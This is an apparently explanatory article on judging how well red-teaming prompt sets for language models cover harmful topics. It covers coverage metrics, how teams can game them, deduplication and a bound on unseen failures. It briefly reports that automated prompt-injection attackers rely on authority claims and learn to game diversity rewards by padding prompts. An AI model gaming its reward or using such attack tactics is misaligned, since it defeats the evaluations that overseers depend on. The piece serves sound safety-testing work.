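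Real attackers show the same pattern. In *AutoPI*'s tests, a search that kept refining one strong starting attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and succeeded with 20 of 34 techniques. With the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario, a search that worked through the whole list of techniques broke 42.9% of scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. The attacker CtH broke more scenarios than either search, and over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority.

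People may also notice sameness that a score doesn't capture. Beutel and colleagues remark that attacks from an earlier method, which rewarded novelty, seemed diverse by their metrics but looked fairly uniform to people.

### When the embedding merges two topics

Suppose the embedding doesn't separate overdoses from medical advice, so texts on these two topics also have a cosine of 0.7. Every overdose request in the reference sample is then 0.775 from some prompt in set B. Set B's relative covering radius falls from 1.265 to 0.775, the same as for sets A and C, so that line of the report no longer shows the gap.

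The energy distance still shows a problem but suggests the wrong cause. The merged topic holds 25% of the reference texts but only 14% of set B, which gives an energy distance of 0.007 and makes it look as if the team has written too little about medical advice. If the team replaces some of its other prompts until medical advice makes up a quarter of the set and the other six topics an eighth each, the energy distance falls to zero. All three distance scores then match those of random draws from the target, even though the set still contains no prompt about overdoses.

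An acceptance test should catch this if it includes pairs such as a question about a safe dose and one about a lethal dose. A count of prompts by topic label would also catch it, and doesn't depend on the embedding.

### How people can game a coverage score

Once a budget or a release decision depends on a coverage score, people have a reason to raise the score with as little effort as possible. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the usual wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, arguing that as developers optimise for a benchmark, its score increasingly reflects the optimisation instead of the ability it was meant to detect.

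Each score in the audit can be gamed in its own way. A single prompt about overdoses would cut set B's covering radius to 0.775, although one prompt hardly tests the topic. Also reporting the distance to the tenth-nearest prompt would guard against this, since that distance stays at 1.265 until the set has ten such prompts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a similar minimum for machine-learning systems in general, so that a situation with only a few examples doesn't count as covered.

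Mean pairwise distance can improve when a team adds irrelevant prompts. If a team spread its prompts evenly over the eight topics and cake recipes, the mean distance would rise from 1.204 to 1.210. The energy distance would get worse, from 0 to 0.007, because it compares the prompts with the target.

Rewording prompts can inflate many coverage scores, because embeddings can place restyled versions of one prompt far apart. Automated attackers find such tricks without anyone intending it. For example, the attacker that Beutel and colleagues trained learned to pad its prompts, and *AutoPI* cites a report that attackers tend to exploit rewards for diversity.

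People can also choose the embedding after seeing the results. When Su and colleagues compared essays by humans and language models, the Vendi score was 89.0 for the humans and 83.8 for the models with an embedding of meaning, but 3.3 and 1.57 with an embedding of style. Someone who wanted the AI essays to look varied would report the scores based on meaning. The 22 measures in that software and three embedding models give 66 scores to choose from.

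### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to write down the target, its weights, the embedding model, any correction and the exact scores before anyone writes a prompt. Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, as medical researchers do for drug trials. A team can still add another score afterward, but should label it as a later addition.

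The next step is to remove near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, had a near-copy in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, about 89% did, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

Duplicates also make results look more certain than they are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harmful queries for shared strings of characters and found that they amounted to 162 distinct ones. A confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is therefore too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

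Prompts that aren't copies can still have correlated outcomes. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation of outcomes within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 2,800 prompts are equivalent to about 1,470 independent ones.

Automatically removing near-copies can delete prompts that differ in risk from the ones kept. Frias's instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so a filter set at 0.95 would delete one. Counting shared characters has the same weakness, since changing one word leaves most of the text the same. It is safer to have a program group the near-copies and a person keep those that differ in risk.

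Finally, someone outside the team can keep the reference sample hidden. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold such collections under controlled access. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that publishing a metric makes it easier to game, but that outsiders can't properly analyse a system without knowing the metrics behind it. As a compromise, the team can publish the formula, the embedding model and how it drew the sample, and keep only the texts secret.

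The team needs reference texts to find gaps while it writes prompts, so it should have one sample for that and a second, hidden sample for the final score. Each score the team learns reveals a little about the hidden sample, so the holder should compute the score only once or twice, not after every batch of prompts. Hiding the sample doesn't protect mean pairwise distance, which doesn't use a reference sample.

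### Estimating what the tests haven't found

A coverage score doesn't show how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. Statisticians have an estimate for that, which needs no distances. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on German Enigma ciphers. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that has not yet turned up in a sample, by

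(number of types seen exactly once) / (sample size).

Suppose a team runs 400 prompts drawn at random from the target and gets 60 failures. People sort these into ten types, which occur 30, 14, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Five types occur once, so the estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure is 5/400, or 1.25%.

This is because, if we put the 400 results in random order, the last one is a new type of failure exactly when its type is one of the five that occur once. The probability of that is 5/400. Strictly, this is the chance of something new after 399 prompts, but one more prompt makes little difference.

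The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the sample size. For 400 prompts, that worst case means a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points, three times the estimate itself. Teams should therefore report an upper bound as well.

Repeated checking adds another problem. A team that recomputes an ordinary bound after every batch and stops at the first low value will tend to stop on a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a bound that stays valid however often the team looks. It works like a series of bets that the missing mass is below some value u. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and after each test multiplies it by

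1 + λ(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the missing mass is at least u, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units in that time. If it does reach 20, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the missing mass is below u.

With u = 0.05 and λ = 1, the money reaches 20 after 62 tests in a row without a new type of failure. A single new type would multiply the money by 0.05, cancelling the gains from about 61 tests. New types are common early in testing, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

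They tried the method on real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. Certifying that the missing mass was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total rose to 8,943.

The method requires random draws from the target, or from another distribution whose relation to the target is known. None of the three prompt sets qualifies, because people chose what to write. A team would need a separate random sample, such as the 400 prompts in the example.

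The estimate also depends on what counts as a new type. If someone grouped the five failures that each occurred once into a single type, that type would have occurred five times and the estimate would fall from 1.25% to zero. Li and colleagues allow a team to decide what is new by embedding similarity, but the team could then miss new failures if the embedding places different types close together. Their bound also ignores severity, so a very rare catastrophic failure counts the same as an equally rare minor one.

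### A one-page report

The following template is filled in for set B, using the embedding that separates all eight topics. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for set B |
|---|---|
| Target | Requests on eight listed topics, equally weighted; fixed before anyone wrote a prompt |
| Reference sample | 8,000 texts, 1,000 per topic; another team holds them |
| Prompt set | 2,800 prompts, after removing 310 near-copies |
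| Embedding | Model name and version; whole prompt embedded; no correction |
| Acceptance test | Changes of topic 97 of 100; rewordings 93 of 100; small edits 58 of 100 (fail) |
| Energy distance | 0.009; 95% of shuffles give 0.0002 or less |
| Relative covering radius | 1.265; random draws from the target give 0.775 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.195; random draws from the target give 1.204 |
| Worst-covered texts | A person read the 50 farthest; all concern overdoses and none is junk |
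| Technique coverage | 9 of 20 techniques, from 168 successes |
| Attack success rate | 168 of 2,800 prompts (6.0%), one response per prompt |
| Missing mass | 1.25%, from a separate random sample of 400 prompts |
| Claims these figures do not support | That the model is safe on overdoses; that the set covers small changes such as a different dose; that the model resists the 11 techniques without a success; that rare failures are absent |

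The report should include the formula for each score, because the same name can refer to different formulas. Su and colleagues found that one paper uses "Remote-Clique" for the sum of all pairwise distances and another uses it for their average. Comparison values are just as important. When nine researchers tried Su and colleagues' software, one complained that its documentation gave little help in deciding whether a difference between two scores was meaningful.

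Success rates need exact counts and a stated unit. Anthropic's Claude 2 report gave four flagged prompts out of 328, but the company had drawn five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per response from this, although responses are what users receive. In nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

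A team that tried several versions of an attack should report the success rate of each, not just the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that researchers often already run several versions to choose the one they publish, so reporting them all adds little work.

Technique coverage should be reported with the number of successes, because coverage grows as successes increase. *AutoPI* found that its full method covered 31 techniques and the best rival covered 22. When it compared 98 successes from each attacker, the gap shrank to an average of 22.9 against 20.4.

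The last row is the most likely to be missing, and the team should write it from the rows above. The failed test on small edits rules out any claim about changed doses, and the farthest texts rule out any claim about overdoses. The report should also give the number of attempts with each technique, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the model resisted the 11 techniques without a success or the team tried them badly or not at all.
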